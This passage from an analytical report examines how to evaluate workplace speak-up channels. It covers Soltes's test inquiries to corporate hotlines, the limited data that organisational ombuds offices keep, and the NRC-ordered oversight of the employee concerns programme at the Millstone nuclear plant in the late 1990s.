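- A city councillor wants to use the company's car park for his child's school. The councillor may later vote on planning decisions that affect the company.
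- A supervisor has suggested holding back some invoices.
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally, holding a swastika sign. The writer is afraid to work with him.
- A manager gives an important client to the staff who drink with the client. The writer does not drink for religious reasons.

Each inquiry asked for advice about something still undecided, which gave the company a reason to write back. If Soltes had reported a past theft, he might never have learned what the company did, since companies usually keep the results of investigations private. He asked experienced compliance officers to check the drafts, and they told him the first versions were too precise and well written to seem real.

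He dropped his plan to send the inquiries by phone because the people answering took down the same story in very different ways, and one company's line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. He used online forms instead, so every company received the same wording. He sent the inquiries in random order over two months, checked back about two weeks after each one, and ignored automatic acknowledgements.

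#### Obstacles to reporting

In the 2018 draft, 49 of 250 companies, about one in five, had at least one obstacle to reporting. Soltes could not test another 19, often because they published their hotline details only on an internal network. He recorded 53 obstacles, 43 of them on websites. The most common, found 20 times, was a link to the hotline contractor's general page with no way to reach the right company.

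Most of the 53 obstacles were nuisances that a determined person could get past. Under Soltes's stricter definition, which covers faults such as a disconnected line or a bouncing email, 16 of them were broken channels. They affected at most 16 companies, or 7% of those he could test, and some of those companies had another channel that worked. The headline figure of one in five is accurate, but it does not mean that a fifth of companies could not receive a report.

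Two of the rarer faults would alarm a frightened employee more than a dead link. At one company, the woman who answered told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his supposedly anonymous report. At another, the anonymous email address accepted messages only from named company accounts.

Soltes also read what all 250 companies told their staff about anonymity, usually in the code of conduct, and found that 33 of them, or 13%, discouraged anonymous reports. Companies with a larger number of recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this, with an estimated likelihood of 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three. Companies may want names because named reports are easier to investigate, but discouraging anonymity could silence people where the risk of misconduct is highest.

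Obstacles, however, were more common at companies that, on other evidence, seemed to have stronger financial controls. Soltes suggests that such companies may get fewer calls, so nobody notices when the line fails. Hotlines may also stop working over time, for example when a web address changes but the code of conduct still lists the old one.

#### Answers to the inquiries

Once an inquiry arrived, companies usually replied. The draft gives the figures for each one.

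| Inquiry | Companies | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average days to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor and car park | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Delayed invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Drinking with clients | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

Of 638 inquiries, 64 (10%) got no reply in time. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they say companies set up hotlines only to protect themselves and ignore the complaints. The result supports this conclusion only for large companies whose web form or email address worked. Smaller companies have fewer compliance staff and may do worse.

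The content of the replies was less reassuring. Most companies sensibly asked for more details before giving an opinion, but 46 answered the question about the car park outright. Of these, 52% said the company could go ahead and the rest said it could not. One wrote that lending the car park would make it a good steward to the community, while another called it a possible improper payment that company policy prohibited. On the invoices, some companies saw a form of financial fraud and others saw ordinary cash management. Two treated the question as a matter for the local personnel department.

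Soltes found little in the companies' size, age or record to explain the differences, but replies signed by a named person were more likely to call the invoice problem serious. The estimated chance was 18% with a signature and 4% without. People who sign their names may take more care, or companies with careful staff may ask them to sign.

### What a test report can and cannot show

With test reports, the tester knows how many concerns were sent, what each one said and when, so an unanswered message is a visible failure. A count of real reports depends on how many concerns people have, which is unknown, and on how willing they are to raise them. Test reports remove both factors, leaving only whether the channel works and whether anyone responds. Because every company gets the same words, a tester can also compare the quality of their answers, which no count of real reports allows.

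An invented reporter has no manager who can punish them, so Soltes's method cannot measure retaliation. It also cannot show whether real employees know about the hotline or dare to use it. Most importantly, it measured only the first reply. Soltes never answered the companies' follow-up questions, because doing so would have wasted their time and required him to invent realistic names for car parks and accounts.

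A hotline might reply politely to a test inquiry within a week and still fail to act on real reports. An audit manager at ADT, a home security company, described a hotline that received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but where, before 2014, nobody adequately investigated those that could have been followed up. More than seven calls over two years concerned the same theft, which cost over $100,000 and might have cost $7,000 if someone had acted on the first call. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers took no steps after numerous hotline reports that staff were creating fake customer accounts.

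A handful of tests also cannot rank companies whose hotlines mostly work, though it can identify hotlines that have failed. A hotline that ignores one message in ten will answer all four inquiries about 66% of the time, and one that ignores one in a hundred will do so 96% of the time, so a tester would struggle to tell them apart. A hotline that ignores half its messages would answer all four only 6% of the time. Even 20 answers out of 20 are statistically compatible with a hotline that misses about one message in seven.

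Sending false reports raises ethical problems too. Harvard's ethics board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, since the inquiries went to companies, not people. The university's lawyers were more worried, because a company that spent money after a false statement might sue. Soltes therefore used words such as "suppose", never claimed outright to be an employee, and agreed not to name any company. Despite these precautions, one company said it had hired an outside forensics expert to look into the invoices.

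Test reports also pose a subtler risk to real reporters. Investigators who know that some messages are tests may be slower to believe the next strange one, and employees who learn of the tests may wonder whether anyone takes reports seriously. An employer or regulator could reduce both problems by running such tests openly. It could get the board's consent in advance, let one senior person stop an investigation before it becomes expensive, avoid accusing any real person, and tell staff afterwards what it had found.

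Soltes wanted the authorities to run similar tests. Prosecutors tend to rely on evidence of a hotline's effectiveness that the company itself produces after they have charged it. He proposed that the FBI call the hotline before any charge, when the company has had no chance to repair it. Regulators had not usually checked hotlines, and auditors' duties did not traditionally include it, although a call to find out whether anybody answers takes only a few minutes.

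## Ombuds offices that keep few records

Soltes could send every hotline the same questions and compare the written replies. An outsider could check in the same way whether an organisational ombuds answers the phone, but could test little else about the office. The ombuds talks through the options with a visitor, the profession's word for someone who comes for help, and the visitor chooses one. The visitor or a manager usually makes any change that follows. The ombuds may never hear how things turned out, and shreds the notes of the conversation.

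Many offices still publish annual reports with figures, especially at American colleges and universities. Most of those figures describe who came and how they felt about the visit.

### How many people come

The simplest measure is the share of staff who visit in a year. Auburn University's *2011 2012 Ombuds Report* (2012) gives the usual range for colleges and universities as 1% to 5% of the people an office serves. English guardians are in the same range, with about 2.2 cases per 100 staff in NHS trusts in 2025/26.

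However, offices count different things. Montgomery College's *ombuds update fall 2016* (2016), from a community college in Maryland, gives 115 employee visitors for the year. Prince William County Schools, a school district in Virginia, reported 298 visitors in 2022/23, 54% more than the year before, but parents and students also use that office, so dividing the figure by the number of staff would not give a rate of staff use. The district counts each person who experiences a conflict as one case, so ten teachers in dispute with the same principal would make ten cases. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Ombuds Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists 231 visit contacts and 1,252 concerns. Mistaking concerns for people would therefore make the office look more than five times as busy as it was.

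Counts of visits to ombuds offices have the same main source of bias as guardians' totals, because visits rise when an office advertises itself, when staff come to trust it, and when work gets worse. The International Ombuds Association has an ombuds for its own members, and its *IOA Ombuds Annual Report 2025* (2025) calls that year's 33 cases a "notable increase in utilization". Members may have got used to the service, but they may also have had more to complain about.

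Rowe suggested in 2010 that comparing the mix of visitors with the mix of the workforce is more informative. If night staff are a third of the workforce but a twentieth of the visitors, either the office isn't reaching them or they have fewer problems, and the ombuds can find out which.

### What they bring

Offices also sort visitors' concerns into categories. Montgomery College's *ombuds update fall 2013* (2014) uses nine, including pay, relationships with supervisors, and values and ethics. One covers safety, health and the physical environment. The update's chart compares full-time faculty with other staff.

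These figures depend on how visitors describe their problems, because Auburn's ombudsperson does not investigate or try to verify what they say. A technician who complains that a supervisor shouted at him will probably be counted under relationships with supervisors, even if the supervisor shouted because the technician had refused to skip a safety check. A zero under safety may therefore mean that nobody saw a hazard, that people reported hazards to someone else, or that hazards were counted under another category.

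In its breakdown by type of visitor, Auburn also leaves a line blank if an issue came up only once or twice, so that nobody can work out who raised it. But the most serious hazards are often the ones that only one or two people have noticed.

### What visitors say about the office

Among offices that want to know whether they helped, most send visitors an anonymous survey. Montgomery's office had received 35 completed forms by 20 December 2013, a 40% response rate, which implies about 88 employee visitors. The Medical College of Wisconsin reports an 80% satisfaction rate for 2017 to 2020.

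Nonresponse is the main problem, as it is with guardians' question about speaking up again. If 40% of visitors replied and 80% of those were satisfied, the true share of satisfied visitors could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Because the forms are anonymous, the office cannot follow up with people who did not reply, or check later whether a satisfied visitor's problem came back. Rowe noted that the feedback is almost all praise in some organisations and sharply split between praise and anger in others. She thought the written comments were still useful, because they show an ombuds what helped and what didn't.

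Survey questions can also be worded in ways that favour a good result. Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues (2026) offer 12 sample questions in *How to Collect and Communicate Operationally Useful Data*. Ten are favourable statements for the visitor to agree with, such as that the ombuds understood and respected the visitor's thoughts and feelings. None of the 12 asks whether the problem was solved or whether anyone punished the visitor for raising it, so an office could score perfectly even if none of the hazards reported to it were fixed.

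Another approach is to ask visitors what they would have done without the ombuds. MWI (2026), a company that provides ombuds services, has published some of the answers it received. One visitor would have resigned and another would have hired a lawyer. A third wrote, "I may not have done anything", and described the ombuds as a catalyst for taking action.

The third answer matters most for safety because it describes a concern that would otherwise have gone unheard. If ten of 35 visitors gave it, the office could reasonably claim to have heard some concerns that would not have been raised elsewhere. But MWI chose which answers to publish, and quotations cannot show how common each answer was. People are also poor judges of what they would have done, and someone who has just had a sympathetic hearing may exaggerate how desperate they were beforehand.

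Employers may also misread the survey answers. When a visitor says they would otherwise have gone to a lawyer, the employer may count that as a saving. But if the complaint was about a dangerous laboratory, a lawyer's letter would have put the employer on notice, and the conversation with the ombuds did not. The survey doesn't cover what happened next, so it can't show whether going to the ombuds instead made the laboratory safer.

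Rowe proposed putting such questions into a survey of the whole workforce instead of a form for visitors. That survey would also ask people who had never used the office whether they knew about it and trusted it. It could ask managers contacted by the ombuds whether the contact had helped. Their views are useful because they see a side of the work that visitors do not, and they have less reason to answer favorably out of gratitude.

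### Costs avoided

Ombuds defending their budgets often argue that they save money on lawsuits. Rowe and colleagues reported that an AI search in 2026 found no methodologically sound comparison of the cost per case of ombuds, personnel departments and lawyers. An AI search is weak evidence that no such comparison exists, but the result fits what Rowe had been arguing since 2010. Rowe and colleagues added that the wider literature on settling disputes strongly supports the belief that informal resolution costs less.

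Escalante and Rowe (2026), in *Identifying, Collecting, Assessing and Communicating Information About Organizational Ombuds Value and Effectiveness*, list several works that make this argument. Their bibliography includes Justice Canada's evaluation of its own ombuds office. According to their entry, the evaluation found that hard data were limited but still concluded that the office saved money. The entry needs checking against the original because Escalante and Rowe warn that the AI they used invented some articles and misattributed dozens, and that they may have missed some errors.

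The most striking examples come from Rowe's 2010 article, which names none of the organisations. In one US federal agency, a new ombuds office cut costly discrimination complaints and freedom-of-information cases to near zero in its first year. In another, a new ombuds settled dozens of class actions through mediation. Agencies may be more likely to open an ombuds office after an unusually bad year, and complaints would then probably have fallen anyway. Complaints would also fall to near zero if staff stopped believing they were worth making.

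Estimates of avoided cost depend mostly on a guess about what visitors would otherwise have done. Suppose an office with Montgomery's 115 visitors assumes that 5% of them would have sued, at a cost of $50,000 each. It would estimate that it saved the college $287,500. If it assumes 1%, the estimate is $57,500. No one could tell from the office's records which assumption is right.

### Changes that others made

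The most useful measure for safety is the number of changes an ombuds prompted in how the organisation works. Montgomery's 2016 report reviews the ombuds' earlier recommendations and gives the status of those the college's president had adopted. This is good practice because a reader can ask the college whether it did what it promised. But a list of adopted recommendations leaves out the rejected ones, and the president might have made some of the changes anyway.

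The University of Oregon publishes a figure that looks even closer to an outcome. Its *Ombuds annual report shows an increase in number of reports* states that 77% of the cases brought to its ombuds programme were resolved, up from 71% the year before. The figure depends on who decides that a case is resolved, and on whether anyone checks again later. The same article says the programme's data were consistent with an April 2022 Gallup survey of university employees, which had found that the campus climate needed work. Most cases can be resolved even when the climate needs work, since an ombuds can settle individual disputes while the conditions that produce them stay the same.

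Rowe's best example concerns repetitive strain injury. After one organisation introduced computers, its ombuds began hearing about painful hands and arms from people in many departments. No single manager would have seen a pattern. The ombuds combined the reports without names and worked with several managers to estimate what the injuries might cost. Dozens of staff then designed a prevention programme, and over ten years both injury reports and costs fell significantly.

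That case could be measured because people report injuries for their own reasons, whether or not an ombuds exists. The ombuds was only partly responsible for the fall, as Rowe herself would say, and other employers were learning about the same injuries over those years. But anyone could check by comparing the organisation's injury figures with those of similar employers, without learning any visitor's name.

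Rowe also described a faith-based organisation that set up something like an ombuds office in one major city. Many years later, allegations of abuse against the organisation emerged in dozens of cities, with relatively few in that one. This is a rare comparison between places with and without an office, but only one city had the office, and it may have differed in other ways, including how willing victims were to come forward.

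### Rowe's checklist

Rowe doubted that any single sound method could measure an ombuds' cost-effectiveness, partly because evaluators would have to decide whose benefits to count. An ombuds is neutral, so an evaluation that counted only the employer's savings would favor the employer. She also pointed out that offices have different missions, and that the people best placed to judge an office are seldom objective about it.

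These are good reasons not to rank ombuds offices against each other, but weaker reasons not to test whether a particular office did what it was set up to do. Rowe accepts that such narrower tests are possible, and thinks the best opportunity comes when an office is new, provided the employer recorded conditions before it opened.

Rowe (2026) observes in *The Rationale for a “Whenever an Outcome” Checklist for Ombuds* that there are almost no metrics for the outcomes of ombuds' work. In this March 2026 paper, she proposes a way to record some outcomes using only a pad of graph paper. The ombuds writes one kind of achievement at the top of each page and, whenever they learn of an outcome of that kind, ticks a random box on the page.

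The sample list includes changes to policies and procedures, better morale in a department, and savings from fewer lawsuits. Some entries are directly about safety, such as a high probability of having helped to save a life or prevent a likely disaster. The pages carry no dates, so that an ombuds who is asked about the list won't be able to remember when they ticked an item. Ombuds who share an office use identical pads with typed headings, so that nobody's handwriting is on them. A second list, the Friday Checklist, covers what the ombuds did that week and which options visitors chose.

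The checklist keeps ombuds from forgetting what they learn. An ombuds who hears in a corridor that a policy has changed may have no file to record it in, and may forget it before the annual report is due. The checklist also costs almost nothing and identifies nobody.

The tally of ticks has large gaps as a measure of effectiveness. Rowe says the ticks are self-reports, not scientific measures. They record only the successes that the ombuds happens to hear about. Suppose two offices each handle 100 cases. The first helps solve 40 problems and hears about half of them, while the second helps solve 25 and hears about 80%. Both end up with 20 ticks, so nobody could tell from the ticks that the first did much better.

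There is no page for cases that ended badly and no count of all cases, so the ticks can't be turned into a success rate. One success can also earn several ticks. For example, an ombuds who helped to prevent a chemical leak could tick the pages for averting a disaster and for reducing operational, financial and reputational risk. For entries that begin with "high probability", the ombuds also has to judge what would have happened otherwise, which is often the hardest part of an evaluation.

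An office could fix much of this and still use graph paper. Each closed case could get one tick on one of four extra pages: problem solved, problem not solved, visitor worse off, or not known. The ticks would then add up to the number of closed cases. The "not known" page would probably have the most, and its total would help readers judge how far to trust the other three. Starting a new pad each January would give yearly totals without dating any case.

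### Auditing the office

Evaluators can also examine how an office treats people, leaving aside what happens to them later. In *The Visitor Experience and Standards Alignment Audit*, Patrick (2023) describes a method she developed as an ombuds at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She based it partly on ideas that Jan Carlzon, a Swedish airline executive, had used to improve customer service.

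The staff first agree on what their professional standards mean. These are independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality, to which Patrick's office added accessibility. They then list every point at which a visitor might come across the office, from hearing about it to the final survey, and look for places where people get frustrated or lose trust. They can do this by acting as visitors, for instance by searching the employer's website without using the word "ombuds" or by leaving a message on the office's voicemail. Finally, they check each point against each standard. For example, a stack of visitors' files on a desk fails on confidentiality even if no visitor complains.

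Patrick's own office found that, after it moved online in 2020, visitors often had to exchange six or more emails to get an appointment. It wrote a standard reply that reduced the number. The audit can also expose conflicts between standards. For example, refusing to use email protects confidentiality but shuts out a deaf visitor or someone who has no private place at work to make a call.

This audit resembles Soltes's test of hotlines, except that the people running it also run the office. Because they already know where the website is, they may not notice that others have trouble finding it. Patrick allows for an outside facilitator, but an employee who had never heard of the office would be an even better tester. The audit is qualitative and covers only access and conduct, so an office could pass without having helped to remove a hazard. Its advantage is that it needs no information about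 individual visitors.

An audit of this kind needs agreed standards. When GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported on federal ombuds in *Human Capital* (2001), they had no formal government guidance on standards, though they had several forums for sharing lessons informally. *A Reappraisal* (Houk, Rowe and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), aimed to develop a framework for comparing federal ombuds offices. Ombuds described benefits including early warning of problems that others were ignoring and lower litigation costs. ACUS urged each office to arrange periodic evaluation, which suggests that such evaluation was far from universal.

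ACUS suggested that colleagues could do the evaluation if an office was large enough, and that otherwise ombuds from other agencies or outside professionals could do it. It wanted evaluators who understood the role, because others might criticise an ombuds for failing to investigate. But fellow ombuds share an interest in showing that the profession works. A team of one ombuds and one person who evaluates other kinds of programme would reduce both risks.

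### More data, less protection

Every field that an office adds to its records makes the office easier to judge and its visitors easier to identify. The risk of identification is greater at a small office. If each of the 115 visitors at Montgomery brought one issue, the office would have only 115 issues to divide among its categories.

| Details published together | Combinations | Average visitors per combination |
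|---|---|---|
| Faculty or staff | 2 | 57.5 |
| Also the issue, in nine categories | 18 | 6.4 |
| Also the quarter of the year | 72 | 1.6 |
| Also the department, if there are 20 | 1,440 | 0.08 |

By the third row, many combinations would contain a single person. A manager who read that one staff member had raised a safety issue between April and June might identify them just by remembering who had been upset that spring. Publishing the same details as separate totals is much safer, because the first three details then produce 15 figures instead of 72.

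Some fields are also less likely than others to identify a visitor. The department and date are the most identifying, but they are of little use in judging whether the office works. Whether the problem was solved is very useful for judging the office and reveals almost nothing about the visitor. An office that can keep only a few fields should record that outcome first, although leaving out the location makes a hazard in a particular department harder to trace.

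Records can put visitors at risk even if they are never published. The International Ombuds Association's *Data about the Value and Effectiveness of Organizational Ombuds* warns that someone could intercept any data held online, and that a court could demand even an offline database. It considers two approaches reasonable. An office can keep its data entirely offline and routinely delete or shred them, or it can collect only data that both show its value and comply with the profession's standards. The first approach protects visitors well but may leave nothing for an evaluator to examine. The second lets each ombuds decide which data comply, so an office that wants to avoid evaluation can interpret the standards as ruling out most data.

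Rowe's suggestions give a fair idea of what ombuds think they can safely collect. They include undated ticks, broad totals, and anonymous feedback forms, which an outside company can gather for a larger employer. She would send the forms to both the visitors and the people they complained about. None of these methods would let anyone follow a concern from the first conversation to the repair, or find out a year later whether the visitor had suffered for raising it.

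The visitor could supply the missing information without appearing in any file. At the last meeting, the ombuds could hand over a card with the web address of a short survey run by an outside company and ask the visitor to fill it in six months later. The survey would have the same questions as a guardian's follow-up call. Many people would lose the card or forget, so the response rate might be even lower than Montgomery's 40%.

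An employer can measure the effect of an ombuds office without any records from the ombuds by measuring the workplace instead. If it opened an office at some of its sites a year or two before the others, it could ask everyone at every site whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves, and compare the answers, injuries and resignations across sites. It would have to start asking before the first office opened.

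## The Millstone nuclear plant: tests set by a regulator

An ombuds decides what to record and seldom has to prove anything to outsiders. But from 1996, the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, could not restart any of the plant's three reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, agreed that workers could raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

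Millstone's speak-up intermediary was its employee concerns programme, an office where staff and contractors could take concerns instead of to their managers. The office first tried to settle a concern informally. If that failed, it investigated, which an ombuds may not do.

### The 1996 order

Northeast Utilities, Millstone's owner, shut down the three reactors one after another between November 1995 and March 1996, the first to refuel it and the other two because safety equipment might not have worked. Callan (1998), then the NRC's senior manager, describes what followed in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a paper advising the agency's commissioners on whether to let one reactor restart.

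From the late 1980s, Millstone workers sent the NRC many complaints about hazards and retaliation. The NRC confirmed many of them and penalised the company, but this had little effect. In September 1996 an NRC review group concluded that the plant had not tolerated dissent, which had led to repeated discrimination against staff and poor handling of their concerns.

Northeast already knew all of this. In August 1991 its own task group had reported a lack of respect and trust between staff and managers, and two more reports, in May 1995 and January 1996, described much the same problems. Managers therefore had a reasonable diagnosis for five years but did not act on it.

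The NRC's order of 24 October 1996 required Northeast to write a plan for handling concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan until its performance satisfied the NRC. The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included a lawyer specialising in wrongful discharge and a former coordinator of another nuclear plant's concerns programme. Team members could not have been directly involved in the work they would oversee, and they had to certify under oath that they were financially independent of Northeast. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, adds that Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Northeast for 12 months after the order ended, so that the prospect of future work would not influence its oversight.

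### Four criteria and their results

The order did not say how anyone would measure success. Little Harbor complained in May 1997 that the company's plan did not make this clear either. By the time of the restart decision, Northeast had four criteria:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve those concerns effectively.
- The employee concerns programme deals effectively with issues that other channels have not resolved.
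- Line managers find and fix trouble spots, meaning groups where people are unable or unwilling to raise or resolve problems.

Little Harbor graded the company on each criterion using its own list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. Grades ran from red through three shades of yellow to green, and red or the lowest yellow meant the plant was not ready. The regulator had required the test, but the company wrote the criteria and paid the firm that graded it.

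The figures below come from Callan and from the NRC's transcript of a public meeting on 19 January 1999, *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999).

| Criterion | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to raise concerns | Concerns brought to the programme | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| | Staff who would take a concern to their leaders | | 89%, late 1998 |
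| Managers' handling | Staff ratings of leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71, November 1996 | 5.80, November 1997 |
| | Staff who said managers followed up safety concerns promptly | | Over 91%, December 1998 |
| Concerns programme | Users who would use it again | 88%, early 1998 | About 83%, January 1999 |
| | Average age of concerns under investigation | Over 50 days, first half of 1998 | Under 32 days, second half of 1998 |
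| Trouble spots | Number still open | 33, mid-1997 | 9, March 1998; 7, January 1999 |

The doubling of concerns is as hard to interpret as the rise in English guardians' cases, particularly since Northeast increased the programme's staff from three or four people to about 25. Investigators substantiated 55% of the concerns from each year, so the extra ones were apparently as well founded as the rest. Callan's paper is inconsistent about the 1997 total. Elsewhere it gives about 14 concerns a month, or 168 for the year.

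Unlike the English national data, Millstone's figures include a count of reports made through the ordinary channel. Anyone on site could file a condition report, a form for recording a fault in equipment, a process or someone's work, and more than 10,000 were filed in each of 1997 and 1998. In 1997 that was over 50 for every concern that reached the programme. If staff had been abandoning the ordinary channel for the special one, condition reports should have fallen.

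Most of the improvement in the ratings of leaders came before June 1997, when they had reached 5.70. Little Harbor was only then starting its first interviews, and several of the new safeguards did not exist yet. The arrival of new senior managers in late 1996 may explain the improvement better than anything the order required.

The most useful feature of the concerns programme was that it distinguished "resolved" cases from "closed" ones. A case was resolved once the company had approved a plan to correct the problem, and closed only after the company had completed the correction. NRC reviewers read 18 case files and, for two of them, confirmed that the company had done the work it described. They also found a case that the programme had closed too early. Two confirmed corrections are thin evidence, but checking them directly tests whether speaking up got a problem fixed, which England's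 national guardian figures cannot show.

The count of trouble spots proved the least reliable measure. Callan noticed that no new ones had appeared even though staff were still stepping in to help groups with problems. Northeast explained that it no longer counted a group if it had caught the problem early. The NRC accepted the policy but warned that the number might no longer be a useful indicator. By January 1999 the company had identified 54 trouble spots and considered 47 settled. Two of the remaining seven involved individual leaders, and a coming reorganisation was expected to move those leaders out. New survey results had also led the company to examine nine more areas.

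Survey answers at Millstone also had a bias that a hospital's would not. Workers knew that the plant could not earn money until the NRC let it run, and many probably thought their jobs depended on good results, so some may have rated their managers too highly. An employee panel that monitored the programme also had to approve the restart, and its members had the same incentive.

### What the third party could see

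Little Harbor could attend meetings, read confidential case files, watch the programme take in new concerns and talk to anyone it liked. John Beck, its president, told the commissioners that Northeast had never refused it access. Workers could also bring concerns to Little Harbor's staff, who encouraged them to go to their managers first, then to the concerns programme or the NRC, and followed each concern's progress.

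With this access, Little Harbor found faults that the company's totals did not show. In July 1997 it reported that the programme was not following its own manual, did not always resolve or close concerns properly, and had lost the confidence of some employees. The number of concerns was on course to double that year, which looked like growing trust. After changes in leadership and training, Little Harbor judged in December that the programme was working effectively.

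Little Harbor's interviews included people who had never brought a concern to anyone. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them to represent every work group and department. It asked whether they would raise concerns, whether they expected the company to handle those concerns properly, and what the general atmosphere was like. If these had been simple random samples and about 85% had answered favourably, a change of less than about six percentage points between the two rounds could have been due to chance, so the interviews could detect a large recovery but not a small decline.

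Little Harbor and Northeast disagreed most in the first year. Little Harbor found that Northeast's original plan did not cover everything in the order, and that its manual for the concerns programme left out off-site contractors and staff qualifications. By April 1998 Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. It fully accepted Northeast's response to 43 and accepted another 24 but wanted to keep monitoring them. Forty responses needed further evaluation, and four recommendations had not yet received a response. Little Harbor had nevertheless recently rated all four criteria acceptable for restart.

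The gap had narrowed by January 1999, when Billie Garde, one of the consultants, told the commissioners that the company's latest reviews of its programme had found at least as many problems as Little Harbor had. The remaining difference was in emphasis. Northeast described its safety culture as firmly established, while Little Harbor called it fragile.

The NRC also had to check Little Harbor's work. In the winter of 1997–98, NRC staff found that Little Harbor was not formally tracking the company's responses to its recommendations and had not yet assessed the employee panel. They also thought its first quarterly report lacked detail, but the second was much better.

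### Retaliation claims

In the summer of 1997, while its plan was under way, Northeast disciplined people who had worked in its training department and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Both episodes led to claims of retaliation and worries that colleagues would keep quiet. Little Harbor independently investigated both. Northeast decided that its treatment of the contractors had been inappropriate and reversed it.

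These cases showed that managers had been punishing people without any senior review, a problem that a company might have missed if it counted only complaints upheld by its own investigators. In response, Northeast created an Executive Review Board, which had to examine every written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal before it took effect. The board considered whether the action might be retaliation, or might look like it to others.

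The board dealt with more than 734 cases in 1998. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, asked for an example of a decision it had changed in an employee's favour. John Carlin, the company's vice president for human services, described one from that week, in which a contractor had ignored its own procedures when choosing whom to lay off. He did not say how many decisions the board had changed that year.

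Still, the board's files listed serious personnel actions whether or not the affected worker came forward, and English guardians have no such list. A reviewer with confidential access to the concerns programme's records could have compared how often reporters and other workers appeared on the board's list. The comparison would miss ostracism and bad shifts, but it would include people who were too frightened to complain or had already left.

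### Concerns kept inside, allegations sent outside

Workers could also complain directly to the NRC, which calls such complaints allegations. Since the NRC and the company each counted the complaints they received, the NRC could compare the two counts.

| Period | Concerns to the company's programme | Allegations to the NRC | Share going to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 71 | 57% |
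| 1997 | 199 | 74 | 73% |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | 10 | 82% |

Millstone's 74 allegations in 1997 were the most of any American nuclear site. Callan did not take this as proof of a poor safety culture, because managers had been urging people to speak up and other plants had kept receiving many allegations after improving their programmes, especially during heavy construction or maintenance. He also reasoned that workers seemed willing to take problems to their employer, since they raised far more concerns with the company than allegations with the NRC.

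That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Some people may have told both, and neither count includes workers who told nobody. Callan also reported that the NRC had substantiated 28% of closed allegations from 1996 and 20% of those from 1997. But 21 allegations from 1996 and 24 from 1997 were still open, and their outcomes could reverse the fall.

In the second half of 1998 the NRC received less than one Millstone allegation a month. Travers cited the decrease as evidence that the safety culture was holding up, although the agency had earlier declined to treat a high number as a bad sign. The NRC's inspector general had just criticised how its staff handled retaliation complaints at Millstone, and John Markowicz, vice chairman of a Connecticut state advisory council on nuclear energy, argued that workers reluctant to use the company's programme might now be reluctant to approach the NRC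 too. The criticism came too late to explain most of the fall, although workers could have distrusted the agency earlier.

The number of anonymous or confidential concerns rose slightly at the end of 1998, which Jackson said seemed to contradict the surveys. Carlin attributed the rise to people who had lost management posts in the reorganisation and wanted privacy. A colleague added that people were moving from anonymous to confidential reports, a sign that they trusted the programme with their names. The company's chart combined the two kinds of report, so nobody could use it to check this.

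### Lifting the order

Unit 3 restarted in July 1998, with Little Harbor still in place. In January 1999 Travers recommended ending the order because the company had kept up its performance for seven months with little help from the consultants. Little Harbor agreed. It had once said the order could end when its presence no longer made a difference, and Beck told the commissioners that this point had come.

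Jackson pressed the NRC's staff on how much they had seen for themselves. The staff had sent evaluation teams, and a contractor had visited about every three weeks, but they had left the systematic interviews to Little Harbor and the surveys to Northeast. She told them they had a duty to inspect this area as rigorously as any technical one.

Many local residents at a public meeting in December wanted Little Harbor to stay until things settled, because the company was cutting its managers from about 126 to 58, preparing Unit 2 for restart and planning to refuel Unit 3. Some proposed suspending the order instead of closing it, so that the NRC could bring the consultants back more easily.

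The NRC had also not yet decided on enforcement in the retaliation case involving the two valve contractors, and Travers did not expect it to act until after the commissioners had dealt with the order.

In a vote published by the NRC (1999), one commissioner approved lifting the order while noting the inspector general's report and the busy months ahead. The NRC lifted the order in early 1999. The commissioner also supported Northeast's plan to keep Little Harbor as an occasional consultant. This meant giving up the 12-month ban on further work, just after Little Harbor had supported the outcome its client wanted. To guard against bias, Little Harbor agreed to assess the plant only if the public and the NRC received its reports at the same time as Northeast's managers. It also promised to keep a free telephone line open to anyone with concerns about the plant.

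There is little evidence on whether the improvement lasted. In The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, which by then owned the plant, said that Millstone still had a concerns programme and that employees did not fear coming forward. This is the company's own account, without the surveys, case reviews and outside interviews that the NRC had once required.

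### One plant, at great expense

Millstone is a single case with no comparison plant, and too much changed at once to credit any one measure. Besides hiring Little Harbor, Northeast replaced its leadership, borrowed managers from other companies, trained nearly all its supervisors and took on investigators. Any of these changes may have led workers to speak more freely.

Few employers could make the same effort. In early 1998 the concerns programme received about one new concern a month for each member of its staff, while a guardian in an English hospital trust now handles nearly seven a month. Guardians do not have to investigate, which explains part of the difference. Carlin, who had worked at four other utilities, called Millstone's processes extraordinary, and the new chief nuclear officer found them effective but slow.

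The wider crisis cost far more. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast, and the NRC fined it a then-record $2.1 million. Most of these costs came from the plant's other safety problems, so they should not be counted as the price of the concerns programme. But the Union, an advocacy group, argues that those problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them.

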